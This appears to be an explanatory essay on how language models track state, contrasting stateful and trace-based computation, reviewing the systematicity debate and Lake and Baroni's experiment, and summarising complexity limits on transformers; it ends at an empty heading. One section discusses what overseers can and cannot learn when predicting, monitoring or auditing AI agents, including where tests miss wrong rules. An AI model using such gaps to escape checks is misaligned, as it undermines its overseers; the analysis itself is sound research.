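# Stateful and trace-based computation in language models, and the limits of monitoring their reasoning

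## What it means to compute from a state or from a trace

Stateful and trace-based computation are two ways for a system to use its past. A stateful system keeps a summary of what has happened so far, updates it with each new event, and acts from the summary alone. A trace-based system keeps the record of events and goes back to it whenever it needs an answer. For example, a bank could store each customer's balance, which is stateful, or store only the deposits and withdrawals and add them up at every visit, which is trace-based. Both methods can give the right figure, but they would tend to produce different mistakes, and an auditor would need different records to check each one.

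The distinction now matters in practice for large language models because many of them work as agents, issuing commands to a computer and receiving the results over many steps, which produces a long record. *StateComp* (2026), a method for shortening such records, reports agent runs with inputs of about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and one input of 203,675. To act well late in such a run, a model often has to do state tracking, working out the current condition of something after a series of changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) lists following a conversation, navigating an environment, reasoning about code and playing games among the tasks that depend on it. A model might do this by maintaining a state or by searching the record only when it needs the answer, and we cannot tell which it did from a correct answer alone.

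### How language models hold on to the past

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the units are tokens. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer context. Each token the model generates therefore becomes part of its later input.

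The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last layer's output is used to make the prediction. The numbers at all these stages are the model's activations. They hold whatever the network has computed about the text, in a form that people cannot read directly.

Most large language models are transformers, whose characteristic operation is attention. When a layer processes a token, attention compares its vector with those of earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a weight, and blends in information from those with the largest weights. If "beta.log is locked" appears near the start of a context and a question about beta.log comes many pages later, attention can retrieve the answer in one step. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought,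 before they answer or act. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so attention can retrieve information from it too.

For attention to work, the transformer has to keep vectors for every earlier token, in a store that engineers call the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token. A recurrent network, which is an older design, has no such store. It has a fixed set of numbers, its hidden state, and it overwrites them at each step. Once a token has gone by, the hidden state is the only route by which that token can still affect the output. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a post from a research group that works on the recurrent model Mamba, gives the general form of the modern versions, known as state space models:

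hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here xₜ is the new input, hₜ the hidden state and yₜ the output. The matrix Aₜ determines how much of the old state is kept, and Bₜ determines what is added from the new input. Since hₜ has a fixed size, a recurrent network has to compress past inputs to fit.

Both designs have drawbacks. Goomba Lab compares transformers to databases and state space models to brains: a state space model cannot read a phone book once and then recite it, but it can in principle run indefinitely with a fuzzy memory of everything so far. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, report that transformers are better at copying text, though the memory and computation needed for each new token grow with the length of the input. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) says transformers have a fundamental drawback for state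 tracking because the input window is their only memory while they run.

### State, defined

The history is the raw record that the model has received so far: the prompt, the events and observations, and its own past commands. It is also called the input trace, and that is the "trace" in "trace-based". (Many papers use the same word for a model's written reasoning, which is a different thing.)

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₜ for the events in the history. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give the update rule for a state as

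sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

so that the new state depends only on the old state and the latest event. By itself this is too weak a condition, since a system could faithfully update something useless. The state must also be sufficient. If two histories lead to the same state, they must call for the same behaviour from then on, whatever events come next.

A sufficient state must hold the information needed for later actions as well as the present one. Suppose an agent looks after two doors, and the present request concerns only the left one. Two histories that differ only in the condition of the right door call for the same action now, but for different actions if the next request is to go through the right door. The state must therefore cover both doors. Mozer and colleagues use the established term "belief state" for such a compact summary, and note that it can be a set of facts or, where the agent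 is uncertain, a probability distribution over possible worlds.

Whether a state is sufficient depends on the task. A door's present position is enough for someone who wants to walk through it, but not for someone who wants to know how often it has opened. By this account, the entire history could also count as a state, with an update rule that appends each event. Goomba Lab similarly points out that every model that generates text from left to right holds some state and changes it at each step, and that a transformer's cache is one such state. A system is stateful in the useful sense when its state merges histories, so that many different records lead to the same state and the differences between them have no further effect.

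### One lock, two histories

Suppose a lock starts locked and someone toggles it three times. It becomes unlocked, then locked, then unlocked. A second lock starts unlocked, and nobody touches it. The two cases are the same for anyone who wants to open the door.

A stateful system treats the two histories alike because, when a question arrives, all it holds about the lock in either case is the value "unlocked". A single number can store this value, with +1 for locked and −1 for unlocked, and each toggle multiplies the number by −1. The first history gives (+1)(−1)(−1)(−1) = −1, and the second gives −1 from the start.

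A trace-based system may handle the untouched lock and the toggled lock differently. The untouched lock's state is written in the record, so the system can copy it. For the toggled lock, the word "unlocked" may not appear in the record, so the system has to find the starting value and every toggle, then work out whether the number of toggles is odd. Copying the last stated value gives "locked", which is wrong here but would be right after an even number of toggles. The system might also miss a toggle that is described in unusual words or surrounded by hundreds of unrelated lines. But a trace-based system that replays the record correctly gives the same answers as a stateful one.

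A transformer can also replay the record by combining events in pairs instead of stepping through them in order. Mozer and colleagues describe how it can compute parity this way, that is, whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Working out whether the lock has changed is the same problem if each toggle is marked 1 and each irrelevant event 0. Three toggles and one irrelevant event then give 1, 1, 1, 0. The first layer combines neighbours, so 1 and 1 make 0, because two toggles cancel, and 1 and 0 make 1. The next layer combines those two results into 1, which means the lock has changed. Eight events would need three layers and sixteen would need four. The intermediate results are net changes over stretches of the record and need not match the lock's condition at each successive moment. The network can do the whole calculation from scratch when it is asked about the lock.

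*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) turns the lock problem into a task for agents. The agent must archive the unlocked log files in a four-file system without touching any locked file. The first observation shows which files are locked. A background job then occasionally toggles a lock and announces which file it changed, but not the new value. A simple program can recover the current values exactly by replaying the visible history, so the agent has all the evidence it needs, but it may not use it. In an experiment in *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent with every needed number in its context got a running calculation right in 7 of 30 attempts, while an agent that did the same arithmetic one increment at a time on a scratchpad succeeded in 26 of 30.

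### Compression and location are separate questions

Whether a language model has compressed the past and where it keeps the result are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. Discussions of "memory" often conflate them.

| | In activations | In text |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed** | The fixed-size hidden state of a recurrent network | A note such as "beta.log is now unlocked" |
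| **Not compressed** | A transformer's cached vectors for every earlier token | The full log of events in the prompt |

The result can also be stored outside the model. *Thinking Machines* (2025), on mathematical reasoning, distinguishes three kinds of state: the state in a model's activations, the state that an outside tool maintains, such as the list of remaining goals in a proof assistant, and the state that a model simulates in its written reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, treat the tokens of written reasoning as the only state that lasts from one step of generation to the next, because a transformer could recompute its cache from the tokens at any time.

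A model can write a fact down in readable text and still fail to use it. Mozer and colleagues give an example from a game in which the model thinks of a number from 1 to 100 and answers "higher" or "lower" to guesses. A player can answer consistently without choosing a number, by tracking only the range that is still open. Gemini 3 (Fast), a Google model, answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The version with written reasoning chose 42 and wrote it down, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that other models may have been trained on this particular failure, so the example shows only that it can happen.

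### Mixed cases, and other names

Stateful and trace-based computation are the ends of a range. The pairwise calculation of parity falls between them, because it summarises stretches of the history but goes back to the raw events to do so. Some architectures deliberately combine the two. Goomba Lab reports that many groups got their best language modelling from networks with roughly three to ten state space layers for each attention layer. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two models that Mouseli and Moayedi tested, combines full attention with linear attention, a variant that works like a recurrent network.

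The software around a model can also change how much the model computes from a state and how much from a trace. *StateComp* replaces some spans of an agent's history with summaries and leaves others raw. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), a deterministic program uses each observation to update a state, starting from the first step, and discards the history, so the language model acts only from the state. A transformer in such a system still attends to every token in its context, but the context no longer includes the history.

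For this reason, the name of an architecture is weak evidence about the kind of computation a network performs. *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (Jiang, 2026) compared where information about the state is readable in the layers of transformers and several recurrent networks. On parity, the recurrent networks concentrated this information in late layers, while the transformer built it up gradually. On a task with nested brackets, the pattern reversed. The result doesn't show how a network uses the information, only where it is readable, but it is evidence against inferring the method of computation from the architecture.

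The terminology also varies. Mozer and colleagues contrast state tracking with retrieval, and argue that transformers succeed as often as they do by turning state-tracking problems into retrieval problems. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish incremental from non-incremental tracking. They test models on stories in which objects are put into boxes, taken out and moved around before a question about one box. An incremental tracker would represent the contents of every box at every point in the story. A non-incremental tracker would gather the relevant information about one box after the question names it, which is what they conclude their models do. "Stateful" and "trace-based" describe much the same contrast.

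### What an observer has to look at

Whether a model computes from a state or from a trace affects overseers' attempts to predict what it will do in a case they have not tried, monitor it for trouble while it runs, or audit it afterwards to establish what an action depended on.

Stateful computation saves the most work in prediction. Suppose a system tracks four locks, any of which may be toggled at any time. There are sixteen possible states and four possible toggles, so an observer who knows that the system is stateful can check it by examining 64 updates. If the system instead works from the record of toggles, there are 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 possible histories with seven toggles, even without changes in wording or irrelevant lines. Some of those variations may change the answer, and the observer could not tell which ones from a summary of the history.

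The saving depends on finding the real state. Someone has to decode the state if it is in activations, or, if it is in text, establish that the model acts on the text and gives it its ordinary meaning. *Parsing the Stream* avoids the decoding by having ordinary software compile the state and give the agent and its observer the same compiled view. After 120 steps of a task, the view took up about 6,000 tokens, while the full history took up about 33,000 and was still growing.

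A state may not give an auditor enough information. Levy and colleagues point out that a state, unlike a log, serves the next step rather than recording the previous ones, and that different computations can end in the same state. An auditor who finds "unlocked" in a system's memory cannot tell whether the system followed three toggles correctly or missed two of them. Mistakes also last longer in a stateful system because a wrong update carries into every later step, while a system that rereads the record can reach the right answer the next time. A trace-based system gives the auditor the complete record, but the auditor still has to find out which parts of it affected the action.

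Mouseli and Moayedi give a reason to be cautious about asking the model as a shortcut. With written reasoning switched off, one of their models, Qwen3-8B, leaned towards the outdated value when asked whether a file was locked after a toggle. Its answers and commands also depended on different parts of the prompt, so even a correct answer would have been a poor guide to its next command.

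## The systematicity argument about structure and behaviour

If a model's own answers are a poor guide to its next command, an observer can instead test it on some cases and infer how it will behave in others. An agent that correctly tracks the lock on beta.log ought to track the lock on gamma.log too, but success with the first file does not guarantee success with the second. Systematicity is the property that the ability to handle one case comes with the ability to handle its structural variants. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks have this property and what would explain it if they did.

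Systematicity is separate from statefulness. A stateful system could update one file's entry correctly and mishandle another's, while a trace-based system could replay the record of any file by the same rule. In either kind of system, systematicity reduces the number of cases an observer has to check. If the same rule updates each lock without changing the others, the 64 updates of the four-lock system reduce to two cases: locked becomes unlocked, and unlocked becomes locked.

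### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) compares two kinds of theory about the mind. Classical theories hold that thinking works on structured symbols, much as a conventional computer program does. Connectionist theories hold that it takes place in networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, the forerunners of today's neural networks.

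Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the observation that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". This would be surprising if people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, because a tourist can learn any entry without the rest. The tourist might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn use the term "punctate" for a mind that does, and whose abilities are therefore unrelated.

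The classical explanation is that "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" have the same parts. "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, so a rule that forms a sentence from a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase permits both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this to thought, arguing that nobody can think that John saw Mary without being able to think that Mary saw John, so the mental representations of the two thoughts must also share parts. Each part must also contribute about the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are the exception, because knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand "kicked the bucket".

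A network need not contain such parts. It could have one unit that stands for John seeing Mary and a separate one for Mary seeing John. Researchers' labels for these units look related, but the network contains only the units and their connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that someone could also build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that makes such inferences only from premises with an odd number of clauses. They describe connectionist architecture as "utterly indifferent" among these possibilities.

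They accept that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, as computer hardware runs a program. But they claim that the symbolic structure, rather than the network itself, would then explain the systematicity.

### What a list leaves unexplained

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reduce the dispute to a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "saw", the sentences cover every way John and Mary can see each other or themselves. A speaker could produce them with a rule that allows either name on either side of R. A list of the four sentences would work equally well, and would probably be the simplest way to implement such a small language. But if every speaker turned out to have all four sentences, the list would not explain why no speaker had only three.

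A test limited to the four sentences cannot distinguish the rule from the list, but the difference appears when something changes. In *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, Aizawa (2020) treats the connection between two thoughts as counterfactual, meaning that a person would not have the capacity for one without the other. If the thoughts share parts, someone who loses the concept of John loses the capacity for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Losing one symbol does not imply losing any other if each whole thought has its own symbol.

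If we add a third name, the rule produces all nine sentences at once, while the list needs five new entries. With 20 names and 10 relations, a rule can build 4,000 sentences from 30 words. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) expect a similar difference in how much training data learners need. If a grammar allows every combination, the data a systematic learner needs should grow in proportion to the number of concepts, while the data an unsystematic learner needs should grow exponentially.

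### Replies from Smolensky and Aizawa

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky agreed that symbolic systems get systematicity almost automatically and that networks need special design to achieve it. His paper *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* proposes a way to build structured representations out of a network's activity. Each item is represented by one vector and each role it can play by another. Multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second gives a grid, the tensor product, which binds the item to the role. The network adds up the grids to represent the whole structure.

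For example, let John be a = (1, 0) and Mary be b = (0, 1), and let the roles of seer and seen be r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

John saw Mary: a⊗r₁ + b⊗r₂, a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)

Mary saw John: b⊗r₁ + a⊗r₂, a grid with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

Multiplying either grid by r₁ recovers the vector for the seer, which is (1, 0) in the first sentence and (0, 1) in the second. The same vector stands for John in both sentences, so the network has something that corresponds to the part they share, even though the information is spread over many units.

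Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this answer in 1990. According to Hadley, their objection rested on a principle of nomological necessity, meaning necessity under the laws of nature. Smolensky's network can represent both sentences, but they wanted an architecture in which anything that could represent one had to be able to represent the other. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better if they were right. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still argued that the solution did not work.

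Aizawa applied the same demanding standard to symbolic systems and found that they fail it too. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a machine that writes sentences from a stock of names and verbs. Its program allows "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reversed versions, even though it builds sentences from reusable parts with stable meanings. An advocate of symbols can assume that the program has no such restrictions, but an advocate of networks can add a similar assumption. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, a review of Aizawa's book, reports that Aizawa compares such assumptions to the circles that Ptolemy's astronomy had to add to match the apparent backward motion of the planets,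 and that nothing else in the theory required.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a symbolic system has to be more complicated to be unsystematic. For example, a grammar that lets John appear only as the seer needs two categories of name, while a grammar without that gap needs one. This seems a fair defence of symbolic theories as explanations of human thought. It is less useful to someone inspecting a trained network, because nobody wrote the network's rules and training may not have found the simplest ones. The inspector would have to establish both that the network has reusable parts and that it treats them alike.

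### Lake and Baroni's experiment

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with an ordinary transformer. They invented a small language in which strings of nonsense words stand for rows of coloured circles. Four words each name a colour, and three others are functions. If "dax" is red, "wif" green and "lug" blue, then:

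- "dax fep" is red red red, because "fep" repeats the colour before it three times;
- "wif blicket dax" is green red green, because "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second;
- "dax kiki lug" is blue red, because "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it.

The functions also combine, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green. Lake and Baroni showed people 14 examples and asked them to work out the colours for 10 new strings. They recruited 30 people and kept the 25 who passed the attention checks. The examples stayed on the screen, so the task did not depend on memory.

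The transformer had about 1.4 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network received the examples and a new string as a single input and had to output the correct circles. They call the method meta-learning because it trains the network to learn a new language from examples. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so the network had to infer the meanings from the input alone.

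People gave the exact answer in 80.7% of cases and the network in 82.4%. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. When Lake and Baroni took the network's most probable answer instead of sampling from its outputs, their best run scored 100%. The network also made some of the same errors as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. This is partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like errors into the target answers during training, at about the rate they had seen in people.

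They also tested the meta-trained network on two established benchmarks, SCAN and COGS. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions, and in COGS it translates English sentences into logical formulas. The network's error rate was below 1% on the tests that put known or newly introduced words into new combinations. On one of these tests, the same kind of transformer without meta-learning was wrong 99% of the time. The meta-trained network failed every time on longer action sequences in SCAN and new sentence structures in COGS.

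### Goodale and Mascarenhas's re-test

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. That network had the best scores, and, they note, Lake and Baroni had reported it as perfectly systematic. They kept the original examples and grammar but generated 100 new strings, and tested each one with every possible assignment of words to meanings. The network was right under every assignment for 51 strings, under some assignments for 24, and under none for the other 25.

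Some of these failures were on strings very similar to ones the network could handle. In plain words, it could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice". It gave the right answer to the second, blue blue blue red blue red, in about 46% of assignments. The figure rises to 70% if answers that fit a second reading of the string, which the grammar did not intend, also count as correct.

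Accuracy also depended on which colour was held back. The name of the held-back colour appears in the examples only by itself, and the network must then use it with the functions. On the string above, accuracy was 62% when this colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. The grammar does not distinguish the two colours, so a systematic learner should do equally well with both.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rules themselves. Training had included only functions whose outputs were two to eight circles long. The network could learn from examples to repeat a colour between two and eight times, though less reliably as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving the colour as it is. It also failed when it only had to copy the answer from the examples. New networks trained without functions of length four could not reliably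 repeat a colour four times, even though their training included shorter and longer functions.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report only one response from Lake or Baroni. Lake privately suggested shuffling the examples, in case their fixed order had caused the failure. Shuffling raised strict accuracy on the difficult string from 46% to 64%, but accuracy still ranged from 41% to 76% depending on the colour. Lake and Baroni had already shuffled the examples during training, so the order should have made no difference to a systematic learner. In their 2023 article, Lake and Baroni acknowledge that meta-learning alone will not let a standard network generalise to episodes unlike those it trained on. That caveat would cover nine repetitions, but not new strings in the original grammar or the difference between yellow and green.

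In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) also found gaps when they tested another version of the network on Lake and Baroni's own evaluation episodes. On the three worst episodes, it scored 41%, 52% and 54%. Ignoring the choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of functions that had already occurred in training, so high scores on those episodes could reflect memory for familiar combinations. Neither team tested people on its new strings, so we don't know how far people would share the failures, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that they would not.

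### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Lake and Baroni measured the wrong thing, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity and the experiment only demonstrated it. Vegner and colleagues similarly distinguish behavioural systematicity, where a model handles structural variants correctly, from representational systematicity, where its internal representations share parts as the variants do.

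Correct behaviour can come from other sources. Vegner and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to match a pair of identical shapes with another identical pair. Researchers took success as a sign that the animals understood "same" and "different", until later work showed that some animals were responding to the overall amount of variety in the display. Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) point out in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* that a model's success at a task described by a rule shows that the model has learned the rule only if it would have failed without it. Researchers rarely know whether it would have failed. For example, if a and b are the only possible inputs, "map a to a and b to b" and "map any input to itself" give the same results.

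Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tried to separate the two with T5, an older transformer from Google. In one task, T5 had to detect whether a sequence contained a repetition. During training, the sequences with repetitions used one vocabulary and those without used another, and the test swapped the vocabularies. The swap would not affect a model that had learned what a repetition is. T5 failed, and it kept failing even after they added a small share of swapped examples (1% to 10%) to its training. Adding such examples was enough for it to succeed at their other tasks, such as copying and reversing sequences.

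Poor behaviour is also weak evidence about what a model represents. A revised version of COGS removed irrelevant symbols from the required formulas and changed other formatting details without changing their meaning. The same models then did much better on new sentence structures, so some of their earlier failures had come from the format rather than an inability to handle the structures. Vegner and colleagues also describe a transformer whose activations contained the hidden variables needed for a task. The model did not use them on unfamiliar combinations, but it succeeded once researchers added a component that took those variables as input.

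The failures that Goodale and Mascarenhas found are also behavioural. They are good evidence against the claim that the network behaves systematically, but the network might still have some structured representations that it uses unreliably. Settling this would require studying the network's internals, for instance with interchange interventions, which replace activations in one run with those from another.

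### When a few cases predict many

An observer can sometimes predict a model's behaviour from a few tests if the model uses abstract structure, but not always. If it applies one rule to every file, its behaviour on a few files should show how it handles the rest. A model that relies on surface patterns would seem to need a separate check for each file name, wording and order of events, but this too is true only in some cases.

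The first half holds when the same mechanism handles every case in question and the test shows what that mechanism does. We can then predict mistakes as well as successes. In one of the episodes that Woydt and colleagues examined, the network systematically treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only example of the word also contained the word for "thrice", which may have caused this error. An observer who noticed the error could predict wrong answers for untested colours.

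A wrong rule can go unnoticed when the test cases happen to agree with it. Suppose an agent treats every toggle of a file's lock as an instruction to unlock it. If the lock starts locked, the agent is right after any odd number of toggles. An observer who tried only those cases would see a perfect score and might conclude that the agent understood toggling. A test with two toggles would expose the error, but testing more file names would not, because the agent treats all files alike.

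The inference also fails when a rule has limits that the observer does not know about. Lake and Baroni's network became less reliable as the number of repetitions rose towards eight, which might have warned an observer that it would fail at nine. But it did better with fewer repetitions, so an observer would have had no warning that it could not repeat a colour just once. The networks that Goodale and Mascarenhas trained without functions of length four had a gap in the middle of their range, so success on either side of a case does not always mean that a network can handle the case itself. A comparable test for agents would go beyond the usual number of files and events, and would also include the values between those already tried.

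As for the second half, some surface patterns are simple enough to predict from very few cases. A person who translates each nonsense word into one circle has missed the functions, but an observer who recognises the habit can predict their answers to most strings. An agent that always copies the last stated condition of a lock is similarly predictable. Surface dependence makes prediction hard when the observer does not know which features matter, as with the network's trouble with yellow. Someone testing such a network might naturally try only two or three colours and miss the problem.

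An observer can estimate how often a system will fail without knowing the rule, the surface pattern or how the system works internally. Since the network was fully correct on 51 of 100 randomly generated strings, it would probably be fully correct on between 40% and 60% of further strings generated in the same way. But the observer cannot tell from this estimate which strings the network will fail on. The estimate also does not apply to strings that someone chooses for a purpose, as the users of an agent choose their requests.

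## Mathematical limits on tracking state in transformers

Behavioural tests sample only some of the inputs a network will meet, but a mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs, including ones far longer than anyone would test. Theorists have proved several results about which state-tracking problems a transformer can solve in a single pass, meaning one run of the input through its layers to produce one token. The results concern what the architecture permits with any weights, trained or untrained.

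### Following objects through swaps

The standard problem in this work is permutation composition, which resembles a shell game. Five balls, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone rearranges them. Suppose the person swaps positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4:

A B C D E → C B A D E → C B E D A → C D E B A

Ball E started in position 5 and ends in position 3. A stateful system needs to hold only the current arrangement, one of 120 possibilities, so it could follow a million swaps. Counting how often each swap occurs is not enough, because order matters. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, the row after them would have been E B A D C.

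Many other tracking tasks include tracking swaps among five balls as a special case. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the examples of a Python program that swaps the entries of a list, a story in which five people trade coins, and a game of chess. In the chess version, a black rook and four black queens represent the balls. A fixed sequence of 12 moves swaps two of these pieces, while White moves one piece back and forth. A system that could track every chess game could therefore track every sequence of swaps, so tracking chess is at least as hard as tracking the balls.

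Whether state tracking is this hard depends on how the task is written. The chess result holds for notation that gives only a move's starting and ending squares, and standard notation may be easier. Merrill and colleagues also note that an earlier test, in which models track objects in boxes, uses a format that is not as hard.

Other tasks can also be translated into swaps. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* cites a proof by the computer scientist David Barrington that these include evaluating true-or-false expressions and simulating any machine with a finite number of states, such as the system of four locks, which has sixteen. A method that could track five objects could handle all of these tasks after a simple translation. Five is the threshold because it is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements can't be broken down into simpler stages in which order does not matter.

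### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Theorists prove limits on transformers by comparing them with circuits built from simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from its input to its output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that circuits suit transformers because both process their input in parallel through a limited number of layers.

The result relies on two classes of problem:

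- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth at every input length. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length, and some gates can count, for example by checking whether more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate combines at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the length.

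*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) sets out the established result that a TC⁰ circuit can compute a single pass of a transformer if the number of layers stays fixed and the network's numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

Tracking five objects through a sequence of swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, because every other problem in the class translates into it. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve it in one pass for sequences of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that the classes are different. If they are right, every such transformer fails on some sequences.

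Nobody has proved that assumption. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) notes that TC⁰ has not even been separated from the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory, which contains NC¹. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional classes.

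### Parity on eight bits, computed twice

The depth that tracking needs depends on how a network organises the calculation. Take a lock that starts unlocked, and write 1 for a toggle and 0 for an irrelevant event. A step-by-step calculation carries the lock's condition along, with 1 for unlocked and 0 for locked:

| Event | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
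| Toggle? | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lock ends up locked. This takes eight updates, and each has to wait for the one before.

An associative scan is the pairwise calculation already described for the toggled lock, in which two toggles cancel out:

- Round 1: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) become 1, 0, 1, 1.
- Round 2: (1, 0), (1, 1) become 1, 0.
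- Round 3: (1, 0) becomes 1.

The final 1 means the eight events together change the lock's state, so a lock that started unlocked is now locked. The combinations in each round can all happen at the same time, so the calculation takes three rounds instead of eight steps. For 1,024 events, it would take ten rounds.

The scan gets the right answer without keeping a running state. Its intermediate results would be the same if the lock had started locked, because the scan uses the starting condition only after the last round. It also never produces a combined result for the first three, five, six or seven events, which would show whether the lock was open at those points.

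In the transformer version that *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* describes, each position runs its own scan over the events so far, so the correct state can eventually appear at every position. The eighth position, for example, combines the net change over events 1 to 4 with the net change over events 5 to 8, without using the seventh position's answer. A researcher looking for a state that is updated and carried forward from one event to the next would not find one, even though every answer was right.

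The scan works because the grouping of events doesn't affect the result, a property called associativity. Swaps have this property even though their order matters. Swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 is equivalent to a single rearrangement that moves the ball in position 1 to 5, the ball in 5 to 3, and the ball in 3 to 1. A scan can combine this rearrangement with the net result of the next two swaps. For any other machine with a finite number of states, each event can be written as a table that lists the new state for every old state, and two successive tables can be combined into one.

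An even shorter way to solve parity is to count the toggles and check whether the total is odd. *M²RNN* (2026) accordingly places parity in TC⁰. The lock therefore illustrates the scan well, but the impossibility result does not cover it.

### Depth that grows with log n

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if its depth grows with log n, where n is the input length. Their network repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times and then runs nine final layers. The weights stay the same for every input length, whereas an earlier construction needed different weights for each length. The network must also work out which tokens to combine in each round. This requires division with remainders, which they showed seven layers can do for small whole numbers.

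If the layers need not repeat, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 of them are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. This formula also shows how much a network of fixed depth could track. With 32 layers there is room for six rounds, since 4 × 6 + 5 = 29, and six rounds cover 64 events. With 80 layers there is room for 18 rounds, which cover 262,144 events. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000, figures that leave out the rounding.)

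The impossibility result therefore does not rule out correct tracking over quite long records. But the construction uses all its layers for one tracking problem, with each event already marked as a token. A language model reading an agent's log also has to use its layers to recognise the events and decide what to do about them.

Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a network with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input. They also trained transformers to track five objects, using only the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. They measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate, and took the best of several training runs for each size. The depth required fitted the formula

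d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so each doubling of the length took about five more layers. By this formula, a network with six layers manages about 23 events and one with 24 layers about 313. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven events.

Some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, remain out of reach for networks with depth of this order, unless two other complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct are equal. An associative scan also requires a compact description of the combined effect of several events. When the state is large and the updates are complicated, there may be no such description, and the network may have to go through the updates in order.

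### How the state moves into deeper layers

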